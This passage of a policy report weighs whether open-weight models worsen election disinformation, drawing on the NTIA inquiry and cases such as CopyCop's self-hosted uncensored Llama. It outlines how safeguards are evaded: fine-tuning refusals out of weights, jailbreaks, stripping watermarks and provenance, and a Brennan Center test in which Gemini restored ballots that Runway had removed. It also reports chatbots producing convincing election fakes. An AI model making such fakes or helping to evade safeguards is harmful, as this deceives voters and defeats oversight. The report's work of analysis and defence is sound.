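# Do open-weight AI models materially worsen election disinformation and influence operations?

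## What the question asks and how it arose

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns an input, such as a typed request, into a useful output. Examples include Meta's Llama language models and the image generator Stable Diffusion. A hosted or closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can therefore refuse requests, record them and ban users. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own or rented machines, which is called self-hosting, no provider oversees their use in this way.

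Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it, and it may use true material as well as false. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to depict an event that never happened. A cheap fake misleads people without using AI. Examples include a real clip slowed down until a politician seems drunk and a photograph of one war captioned as another. Cheap fakes are a large part of why the question is hard, because people could mislead voters with them long before anyone could download a language model.

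### Marginal risk

Determining whether open-weight models worsen election disinformation and influence operations requires comparing a world with them to a world without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that comparison into a method. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular uses.) The paper defines marginal risk as the harm from deliberate misuse that open-weight models add beyond what hosted models and existing technology already make possible.

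The definition has two baselines, existing technology and hosted models, and the answer can depend on which one is used. The first covers what a propagandist could already do with Photoshop, a search engine or a room of hired writers. The second depends on how often a hosted model's provider would have stopped the same job. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that it would. Users talk hosted models out of their refusals (jailbreaking), and some providers let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on a small set of new examples, which can undo its safeguards. An open-weight model might therefore add a great deal over Photoshop but almost nothing over a poorly policed hosted model.

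A developer who releases a model's weights loses control over it. More people can access the model, customise it (including fine-tuning out its refusals), and run it locally. The developer cannot recall the copies and by default does not see what anyone does with them. None of this shows that harm follows, so Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps that a complete argument about misuse would have to cover. They then scored one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse. For disinformation, they chose Micah Musser's 2023 analysis of what AI-written propaganda costs.

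| Step | What an analyst has to establish | How Musser's study fared |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Clear: propagandists who produce content cheaply |
| Existing risk | How much harm occurs without open-weight models | Partial: examples of Chinese and Russian operations, but no analysis of their effect on society |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm, and how well | Missing: some mention of platforms' and developers' efforts, no test of whether they work |
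| Marginal risk | Evidence that open weights add harm despite those defences | Missing: content gets cheaper, but nothing on whether it works or evades defences |
| Ease of defence | How readily defenders could adapt | Partial: the cost of evading monitoring on hosted models, but not what platforms could do |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the argument rests on | Clear |

The most important omission here is distribution. Operators have to maintain fake accounts and evade the platforms' moderators, and Kapoor and colleagues think this expense is "likely to overshadow the cost of content creation", though they give no figures. The broader claim, that influence operations are limited by a shortage of receptive audiences rather than of content, is called the distribution bottleneck.

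Kapoor and colleagues' verdict on disinformation concerns only one paper and amounts to "not demonstrated". Six of the seven studies they assessed fell short in some way, and the exception was a study of AI-made child sexual abuse material. But they say that an incomplete assessment does not make a study wrong. They also concede that their method cannot weigh the benefits of release against its risks, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Some of the co-authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla AI and EleutherAI, which make or distribute open models. That is a reason to check their reasoning, though its steps are ordinary practice in computer security.

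### What "materially" has to mean

A single documented case of a propagandist using an open-weight model would show that misuse happens, but not that it makes elections materially worse. That would require a measurable increase in reach (more real people see the material), persuasion (more of them change their beliefs, their vote or whether they vote) or distrust. Distrust includes the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake.

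An increase in output alone does not count as material worsening. If an operation goes from a thousand posts a month to a hundred thousand but the same few dozen people read them, its effect on the election has not changed. Extra reach also does not count against open weights if the operator could have achieved it with a hosted model or an older tool. This is hard to judge in practice, because investigators can often tell that AI made an image or text but not which model made it.

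### From GPT-2 to the 2024 elections

The worry predates ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, four language models ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but chose not to release the largest immediately. Kapoor and colleagues highlight large-scale disinformation among the company's concerns, while OpenAI (2024) later gave phishing emails as its example. OpenAI released the models from smallest to largest between February and November 2019 so that people could assess the effects at each stage, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse.

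This is rare evidence that bears directly on open weights, but it is limited. GPT-2's writing was weak by later standards, and nine months is a short trial. OpenAI also had no logs of what people did with the weights after downloading them, so it could notice only misuse that became public or that others reported.

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing it openly. The company says it did so because the product would pay for its research and because it could cut off harmful uses, which it could not do with an open release. Stability AI, by contrast, released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and users soon got round the filters against sexual imagery. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence, but somebody quickly leaked the weights, which in effect made the restricted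 release public. The US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to raise concerns about how the company had released the model.

Josh Goldstein and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models would make propaganda better, cheaper and more plentiful, and would draw in political actors who had not run propaganda campaigns before. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and armed conflict, with elections due in India, Indonesia, the United States and many other countries. The ranking came from a survey of experts. It measured their concern about false information in general and did not separate open-weight models from hosted ones. That same month, New Hampshire voters received robocalls in which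 a clone of President Biden's voice, made with a proprietary tool, discouraged them from voting in the primary.

### The NTIA inquiry

In Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden asked for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. In its request for comments, NTIA raised the possibility of a lack of monitoring enabling "mass disinformation campaigns". It had received more than 300 responses by April 2024 (NTIA, 2024).

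Access Now, a digital rights group, argued that bad actors can obtain open models, remove the built-in safety features and produce disinformation and abusive language at scale. This argument is specific to open weights, since it depends on removing safeguards from a copy that nobody supervises. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) added that, over time, falsehoods produced in sufficient volume would end up in the training data of later models and so persist. EPIC's concern is less specific to open weights, because text from a hosted model can enter training data just as easily.

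OpenAI supplied the best concrete example of how hosting a model can help a company stop misuse. Working with Microsoft, it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It pointed out that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. The case concerned hacking, but a propagandist could do the same. OpenAI sells hosted models and so has an interest in the comparison, although it did not ask for a ban on open weights and said that the best American AI ecosystem would include both kinds of release.

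Some submissions did ask the government to restrict the release of certain weights. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) sought to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) stressed that release is irreversible, but its main concern was catastrophe from future systems that surpass human abilities.

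Advocates of open models answered with the marginal risk test. The Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla, 21 other organisations and two dozen academics signed a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Using disinformation as their example, they argued that anyone who says open models make such campaigns easier should first show how easy the campaigns already are with a hosted image generator like DALL-E 3, or with Photoshop. They cited an argument by two signatories, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, that the cost of making disinformation is not what limits it. The signatories acknowledged that openness may sometimes worsen risks, but preferred to enforce laws against particular harms. They thought broad controls on weights would damage research and competition, might prove impractical and might breach constitutional protections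 for speech.

Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, went further and saw no need for a legal distinction between open and closed models. Writing for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours rapid technological development, they compared models to electricity. Nobody regulates power stations, they argued, to stop people "from using it to power TV transmitters broadcasting lies", and the law should punish whoever does the harm, whatever tool they use. They also argued that weights are a form of speech, as an American court had held of encryption source code in the 1990s. Their enforcement argument works well against a domestic campaign consultant but is much weaker against an influence operation, whose organisers deliberately hide their identity and are often in another country. If those organisers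 host the model themselves, there is also one fewer company holding records of their activity.

### What NTIA concluded

In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* adopted the marginal risk test and made it stricter. Its *Background* chapter counts a risk only if it is larger with open weights than with closed ones, larger than with non-AI technology or with models under 10 billion parameters, and larger than the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA admitted that the evidence at the time could hardly settle whether any risk met all three conditions. It also saw a weakness in its approach, since the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights might emerge only after someone had released them.

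NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* contains its findings on elections. The agency wrote that "assessments are mixed" on whether open models, at least at the capabilities of the time, pose disinformation risks distinct from those of proprietary models. It also stated that people were already using open models to make disinformation-related content. It supported this with Access Now's comment, but the sentence it quoted describes what bad actors can and might do, without giving a specific case.

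NTIA concluded that the capacity of malicious actors to make convincing political deepfakes with open models "has introduced marginal risk to the integrity of democratic processes". It also concluded that current open models "may not substantially exacerbate their creation or inflict major societal damage", because people can already make deepfakes with closed models, though it added that the risk may grow as open models improve. These conclusions are in tension, and NTIA's examples do little to support the first. The Biden robocall was made with a proprietary tool. Campaigners in India did use open models to make synthetic videos and address voters by name, but NTIA cited accounts after the election that the feared confusion had not materialised and that politicians had mainly found it easier to reach voters in 22 official languages.

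NTIA showed no such hesitation about AI-made sexual abuse imagery of children and of adults who had not consented. It found that open models increased the marginal risk over both closed models and existing technologies.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time", but to collect and evaluate evidence, be ready to act on it, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, one of the groups behind the joint letter, welcomed the report for finding that many of the supposed reasons for restriction lacked concrete evidence. That is a fair reading of the passage on disinformation, though it would be too generous a reading of the one on sexual imagery.

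### Why the same test gave different answers

Much of the difference depends on what a provider can recognise as abuse. A request to undress a photograph of a real woman is plainly abusive, and a hosted service can refuse it. With an open image model, a user can fine-tune on pictures of her and no provider can refuse. A request for three hundred words against a tax rise looks the same whether it comes from a party volunteer or a foreign agency. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about requests to find flaws in software, and it also applies to political text. Because hosting gives less protection against propaganda to begin with, releasing the weights removes less protection. Political deepfakes fall in between, because a provider can recognise a named politician's face or voice but, as the New Hampshire case showed, may not block the request.

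Before generative AI, making a realistic fake nude took time and skill with photo-editing software. Kapoor and colleagues note that many image models now run on an iPhone or a MacBook. Writing a misleading post or mislabelling a photograph, by contrast, never took much skill.

Sexual imagery and propaganda also cause harm in different ways. A sexual image harms its subject even if only a few classmates see it, and large numbers of such images can overwhelm the investigators who have to process them. Propaganda has to reach people who will believe it. Producing more of it helps propagandists only if the volume overwhelms the platforms' efforts to block it, and NTIA reported that some researchers doubted it would. There was also evidence of real victims of sexual imagery, while the case on disinformation rested mostly on predictions.

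The contrast is slightly less clear than it looks. The fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model, although NTIA reported that most such material comes from open ones. The agency's main example of an open model used to make abuse imagery, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, far below the 10 billion minimum in the agency's own definition. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from small models. If its second condition were applied strictly, the finding on abuse imagery would be hard to sustain. So would the finding on political deepfakes, since most open models able to make them were also below the minimum.

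US policy has since moved further towards openness. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and his Executive Order 14179 required a new AI Action Plan. The Center for Democracy & Technology was among those that submitted comments on the plan that March (CDT, 2025). In the plan, published in July 2025, the administration committed to encouraging open-source and open-weight models, citing innovation and the strategic value of American models becoming a world standard. It also told the federal standards institute, NIST, to remove references to misinformation from its framework for managing AI risk.

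## What open weights give an operator, and who has used them

A provider that hosts a model can control its use for propaganda because it handles every request. The provider loses that control when an operator self-hosts the model.

| Control | On a hosted model | On a self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or a separate filter blocks the request or the output | Learned refusals come with the download, but users can remove them; the provider's filters do not come with it |
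| Logs | The provider can look up what an account asked for | Only the operator has records, if anyone does |
| Bans | The provider closes accounts, though the operator may open new ones | Nobody can withdraw the copy |
| Reporting | Investigators can match prompts to posts and publish the case | Investigators have only what the operation posts in public |
| Marking | The provider can mark output before the user receives it | The operator decides whether to mark anything |

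A model learns to refuse requests during training, and this behavior is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so anyone who can change the weights can weaken it. Most operators do not need to know how, because hobbyists post altered, "uncensored" versions of popular open-weight models for anyone to download.

A provider can rarely recognise propaganda from a single request, so for political text its logs may matter more than its refusals. Comments written in one batch look suspicious when they later appear under the names of unrelated people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes such a case. Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, and investigators found matching text on X and Telegram. The prompts also contained a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa.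 OpenAI banned the accounts. If Rybar had run an open-weight model itself, the comments would still have been public, but OpenAI would not have seen the proposal.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a signal hidden in a model's output. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. A scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses the preceding token to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector that has the sorting rule can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary writing should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which would almost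 never happen by chance.

The program that picks tokens applies the nudge towards green tokens after the weights have produced the probabilities. Someone who self-hosts chooses that program and can use one without the nudge. Stable Diffusion's original code had a similar weakness because it added an invisible mark to each finished image in a separate step, which users could delete. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, consider watermarking unsuitable for catching hostile users because it requires access to the generator.

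A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the note lists the tool that made or edited an image and includes a digital fingerprint of the image's contents. If someone alters the image or the note, the two no longer match. But anyone can remove the note by taking a screenshot, which leaves an image with no record, like most genuine photographs. Self-hosting therefore saves an operator very little work in avoiding provenance records. It helps more with avoiding watermarks hidden in the pixels, because these can survive a screenshot.

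Marks also help only if someone checks for them. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in 2026, requires digital labels on AI-generated images. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots were not checking for them.

Some researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights, so that users can't simply switch it off as a separate step. In 2025 Adam Block, Ayush Sekhari and Alexander Rakhlin proposed GaussMark, which slightly alters a model's weights in a pattern that someone with a secret key can later test for in the model's text. That same year Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues found that existing watermarks for open models did not reliably survive ordinary changes by users, such as fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another. Even a durable watermark would cover only future releases,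 because people could keep using the unmarked models already in circulation.

### CopyCop's altered Llama models

CopyCop, also called Storm-1516, is a covert Russian network of websites that pose as local newspapers, fact-checkers and political parties. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Insikt Group, the research division of the security company Recorded Future, counted more than 300 new sites that year, including 94 aimed at Germany's federal election and at least 141 posing as French media. Insikt Group thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites. He has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

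Most of the AI-written text consists of articles from real news outlets that the network has rewritten with a language model. It posts them so that a site looks established before it carries a fabricated story. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or attracted mentions on social media, and the other 29 were republishing news. Insikt Group attributes the targeted fabrications mainly to the Moscow centre and does not identify the tools behind the network's deepfakes.

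Several pieces of evidence suggest self-hosting. An article from February 2025 contained stray model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. In a French television interview, Dougan showed a script that calls Ollama, a program for running models locally. A web address linked to him had hosted a login page for the kind of chat interface people use with self-hosted models. At a Moscow round table he complained about Western bias in existing models, mentioned an uncensored version of Llama, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train on.

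These clues make self-hosting very likely, but they do not identify the model. Insikt Group judged that an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama was the closest match and named the two most popular versions, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. It calls both "likely" in its key findings, but in the detailed discussion it suggests only that CopyCop is "potentially" using one of them.

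Icard and colleagues tested this attribution on 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. Their method assumes that a language model, when told to rewrite a text, changes AI-written text less than human writing. They measured how much seven models changed the CopyCop articles and 2,385 articles from the mainstream French press. All three Llama models, including the two suspects, changed CopyCop's articles less than the press articles. Mistral and a model based on it did too, and Mistral showed the largest gap. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed CopyCop's articles more. The result is consistent with CopyCop having used Llama, but it does not rule out the Mistral models, or a hosted model, since all seven models tested were open-weight.

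The operators' instructions to the model leaked into the same articles on 50 of the 84 sites. One article ended with the model's own checklist of ten instructions, which included condemning Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky, writing positively about Vladimir Putin and not mentioning other media.

Insikt Group partly blames self-hosting for such slips, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. It describes CopyCop's methods as broadly unchanged, with "only marginal improvements", and counts self-hosted models among those improvements. An 8-billion-parameter model is small, though, and newer open-weight models may make fewer mistakes.

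### What DCWeekly did with a hosted model

DCWeekly.org, a forerunner of the CopyCop sites, posed as an American news outlet and helped launder false stories about Ukraine, including one that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 articles, nearly everything the site published from April to November 2023.

Until 20 September the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that it rewrote stories from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day of the change included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Language models can misidentify themselves, and some open-weight models trained on ChatGPT's output also named OpenAI as their maker. Still, the statement is direct evidence that the site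 used a hosted model, and Wack and colleagues report no such evidence for an open-weight one. They nonetheless call for research on how to stop propagandists from using open-source models.

After the switch, the site's daily output was 2.4 times that of its busier earlier period. The range of topics also widened. Wack and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when an article's content is spread over more topics, and found that the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The operators also used AI to score stories for importance, which probably helped them choose what to publish.

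The increase is hard to attribute to cheaper writing alone. Copying and pasting had already cost almost nothing, and Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time. Human workers could also produce a lot. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its 2016 campaign. DCWeekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months, but most were news taken from other outlets.

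To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed DCWeekly articles to 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Readers rated their agreement with an article's main claim, and the site's credibility, on five-point scales. Both sets raised agreement well above that of people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So AI let the site publish more without an obvious loss of persuasiveness, but it did not make the articles more persuasive. The study measured agreement straight after reading and did not measure effects on voting.

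So the only measured jump in output coincided with the use of a hosted model. Insikt Group does not compare output before and after CopyCop began self-hosting. CopyCop added hundreds of websites, but it registers them in batches, which does not require an open-weight model.

The clearer gain from self-hosting is independence. When the US Treasury sanctioned the Moscow centre in December 2024, it said the centre had built its own server for AI tools "in order to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block their activity", as CyberScoop reported. That quote refers to companies that rent out servers, but a self-hosted model also avoids bans by AI providers. Dougan complained about political slant, which he could change only with weights he could retrain. The value of this independence depends on how often hosted providers would have intervened. DCWeekly published AI-written articles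 for at least ten weeks before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it.

### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI described a case in which a hosted model refused to help with an influence operation. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was soon to be Japan's prime minister and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included amplifying negative comments about her, sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, accusing her of far-right leanings and stirring up anger over American tariffs.

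About two weeks later the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models. Investigators found one of the hashtags from the report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, alongside memes about Takaichi, though few people engaged with them.

The user's other reports described a much larger effort, which the user called "cyber special operations". One referred to 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams used AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, write content and keep internal records. Much of this work appears to have relied on locally run open-weight models, mostly Chinese. A monthly report listed experiments with the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which identifies objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this and competes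 with the makers of those models, although it had reported earlier cases of Chinese users seeking to use open-weight models for social media monitoring and phishing emails.

The evidence does not establish that the operators used open weights to get around the refusal. OpenAI does not say which model, if any, they used to plan the campaign, and several hundred staff could have written the plan themselves. An account on Pixiv had labelled four of its five anti-Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's tools, but another hosted service could have made them. The case does show that one provider's refusal did not stop a well-resourced state, and that such a state says it has self-hosted models it can use instead.

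### How much hosted tools already allow

The security company Pindrop linked the cloned Biden voice in the New Hampshire robocall to ElevenLabs, a hosted voice-cloning service. Paul Carpenter, a magician, told NBC News that he had made the recording in less than 20 minutes for $1. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible after voters had received the calls. With self-hosted software, there would have been no account to suspend.

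State operators have used hosted tools too. In 2024 Microsoft reported that a Chinese influence group had made AI newsreaders with CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In January 2025 Google reported that influence operators were using its Gemini models for research, translation and writing, with Iranian groups accounting for about three quarters of that use. Google saw productivity gains but no new kinds of operation. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated stories and tried to place them in small and medium-sized news outlets under the names of seven invented reporters. Outlets had published some of the stories.

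In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 prompts on each of four hosted image services, which produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 runs. One of the services, DreamStudio, hosts the open-weight model Stable Diffusion, so a provider can also apply controls to an open-weight model.

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, ran a broader study between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six chatbots tested refused to endorse false claims about election fraud, even under pressure. But every tool tested on making fakes produced convincing ones, including an image of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some obstacles were easy to get around, as when Runway replaced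 the ballots in one image with ordinary mail and Gemini put them back at the researchers' request.

The Brennan Center repeated its image tests that October. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had become stricter and now responded to election fraud prompts with cartoons. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found that only one company had made real safety improvements.

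These tests measured what the tools would produce, not how people used them, but they are directly relevant to marginal risk. If even one hosted service will make a realistic picture of ballot fraud, an open-weight image generator adds little for an operator who wants that picture. It adds more when the operator wants thousands of images without relying on an account that the provider might close, or a fake that every hosted service refuses to make. Stricter hosted services would therefore increase the advantage of open weights, even if the open models stayed the same.

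### Why self-hosted use is hard to count

These cases do not show what share of known election deepfakes came from open-weight models, or what share investigators have traced to any tool. Many reports address only whether a deepfake was made with AI. In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes it only as "likely AI-generated".

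Investigators who have identified a tool have usually been lucky or had special access. DCWeekly published a line naming OpenAI, Dougan talked about his models and showed his software on television, and Carpenter confessed. OpenAI and Google could search their own records, which is why much of the documented misuse involves hosted models. An operator who self-hosts, removes stray messages before publishing and keeps quiet would probably not appear in any of these records. The Chinese teams' local models came to light only because a colleague used ChatGPT to edit reports.

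A count of known cases will therefore tend to understate self-hosted use, by an unknown amount. Self-hosting also hides only part of an operation, because the material still has to appear publicly, under accounts that platforms can remove whichever model wrote the posts. According to the Chinese user, platforms removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi campaign's accounts within its first few days.

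## How much of the material reaches voters

The distribution bottleneck argument, that influence operations run short of audiences and not of content, rests on three premises:

1. Misleading content was already cheap before generative AI.
2. Receptive audiences are scarce, and an operation can reach them only through accounts people follow, outlets they trust or advertising it pays for.
3. AI lowers the cost of content but not the cost of reaching an audience.

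If all three premises are true, a cheaper source of text and images changes little, whether the operator downloads a model or uses a hosted one. The third is the most debatable, because AI may also help operators reach people.

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a case that comes close to an experiment on the second premise. In the Rybar operation, which OpenAI calls "Fish Food", one user generated seven tweets with a single ChatGPT prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference.

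Six tweets are a small sample, and each was worded differently. Follower counts differed by a factor of about 700 and views by a factor of about 2,600, so something besides follower count may have affected views. But one model wrote all six tweets in one go, and there is no obvious reason why a self-hosted model would have narrowed the gap in views.

The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell. The list included running X and Telegram accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Another proposal added local agents and large public events. Most of these items are ways of reaching people. The most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000.

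The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi had plenty of staff and, by its own account, access to self-hosted models, but it reached few people. Its YouTube videos had no more than four views each, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. Investigators had probably found only part of the campaign.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, published the Breakout Scale in 2020 to compare influence operations whose effect on opinion nobody could measure. The scale rates how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

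| Category | How far the material spreads | Operations OpenAI has rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese campaigns about data centres, technology and tariffs (June 2026) |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The highest rating in May 2024 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", at the top end (February 2026) |
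| 4 | Mainstream media | "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell", at the low end (February 2026) |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | None in these reports |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None in these reports |

OpenAI's May 2024 report covered five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. Nimmo told NPR that the operations still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (*In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*). They received little genuine engagement, and some of it came from users calling the posts fake.

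The two Category 4 ratings in 2026 came from articles planted in real news outlets. "No Bell", which probably originated in Russia, placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin. He supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed. "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, and regional Argentine outlets appear to have published some of its articles. Both operations did poorly on social media. Typical Facebook posts from "Trolling Stone" drew fewer than ten reactions or comments.

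Planting articles is an old technique. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Russia used a false persona to place articles in real alternative news sites in 2016 and recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020. But AI did help with the more recent articles. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to leave out em dashes, which might have revealed that the text was AI-generated. An article good enough for an editor to accept also reaches the outlet's readers, so AI that improves the writing can also help with distribution.

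The ratings do not show a trend. OpenAI rates only the operations it catches, and these had different operators and aims. The scale also measures the kind of place that material reaches, not the number of people who see it, so an article on a little-read news site can outrank a tweet with 150,000 views. All the operations in the table used ChatGPT, and no comparable series exists for operations that host their own models.

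### Kapoor and Narayanan's 78 cases

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a 2024 essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world.

They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently wanted only to improve their materials. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams, so 35 of the 74 political cases were deceptive.

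For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also found that *WIRED* had mistaken a video with a hired actor for an AI fake.

Cheap fakes were much more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project, an American educational group, collected misinformation about the 2024 US election and found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-made items. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. In one cheap fake from India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for Narendra Modi.

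Kapoor and Narayanan make a good case that the known deepfakes of 2024 did not depend on AI, but their essay has three weaknesses as evidence about influence operations in general. One is the database, which they acknowledge may have many gaps, although a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period had only 133 entries. Both lists include only cases where somebody noticed the AI, so they probably favour striking images and recordings over ordinary-looking text, which is most of what covert networks such as CopyCop publish.

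Cost is also a poor measure of effect. A few hundred dollars buys one fake, but someone with a model can make the thousandth version in another language within minutes, for almost nothing. Two fakes that cost the same may differ in how many people see or believe them. The seven-to-one ratio has a similar problem because it compares the number of items, not the size of their audiences.

The essay does not sort the cases by whether the tool was open-weight or hosted. It addresses open weights most directly when discussing Meta's LLaMA, which Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted would not cause a wave of misinformation. They report no evidence since then of large-scale voter persuasion using LLaMA or any other language model. That fits their prediction, but covert use of self-hosted models would be hard to detect.

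### Other counts from 2024

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, also found few cases. In May 2024 it reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections it examined. It later counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. These later counts include only material that went viral, so they are better evidence of reach than *WIRED*'s list.

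CETaS's final report of the year found no conclusive evidence that AI-made content had changed the result of any major election, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*. But the report did record fake celebrity endorsements and AI bot farms imitating voters, and it warned of damage to public trust. Stockwell's 2025 update, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, described attempts to reduce turnout, more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk, and "data poisoning", in which someone plants false material for chatbots to absorb.

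The lowest figure comes from Meta, which reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on its apps during major elections that year. The denominator is everything Meta's fact-checking partners rated as misinformation, apparently on any subject, which lowers the share. The figure excludes false posts that nobody checked and does not account for views. Meta also had an interest in a low figure, as the owner of Facebook and the developer of Llama. It ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025, so there is no equivalent figure for the 2026 midterms.

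None of these counts separates open-weight models from hosted ones.

### The 2026 midterms

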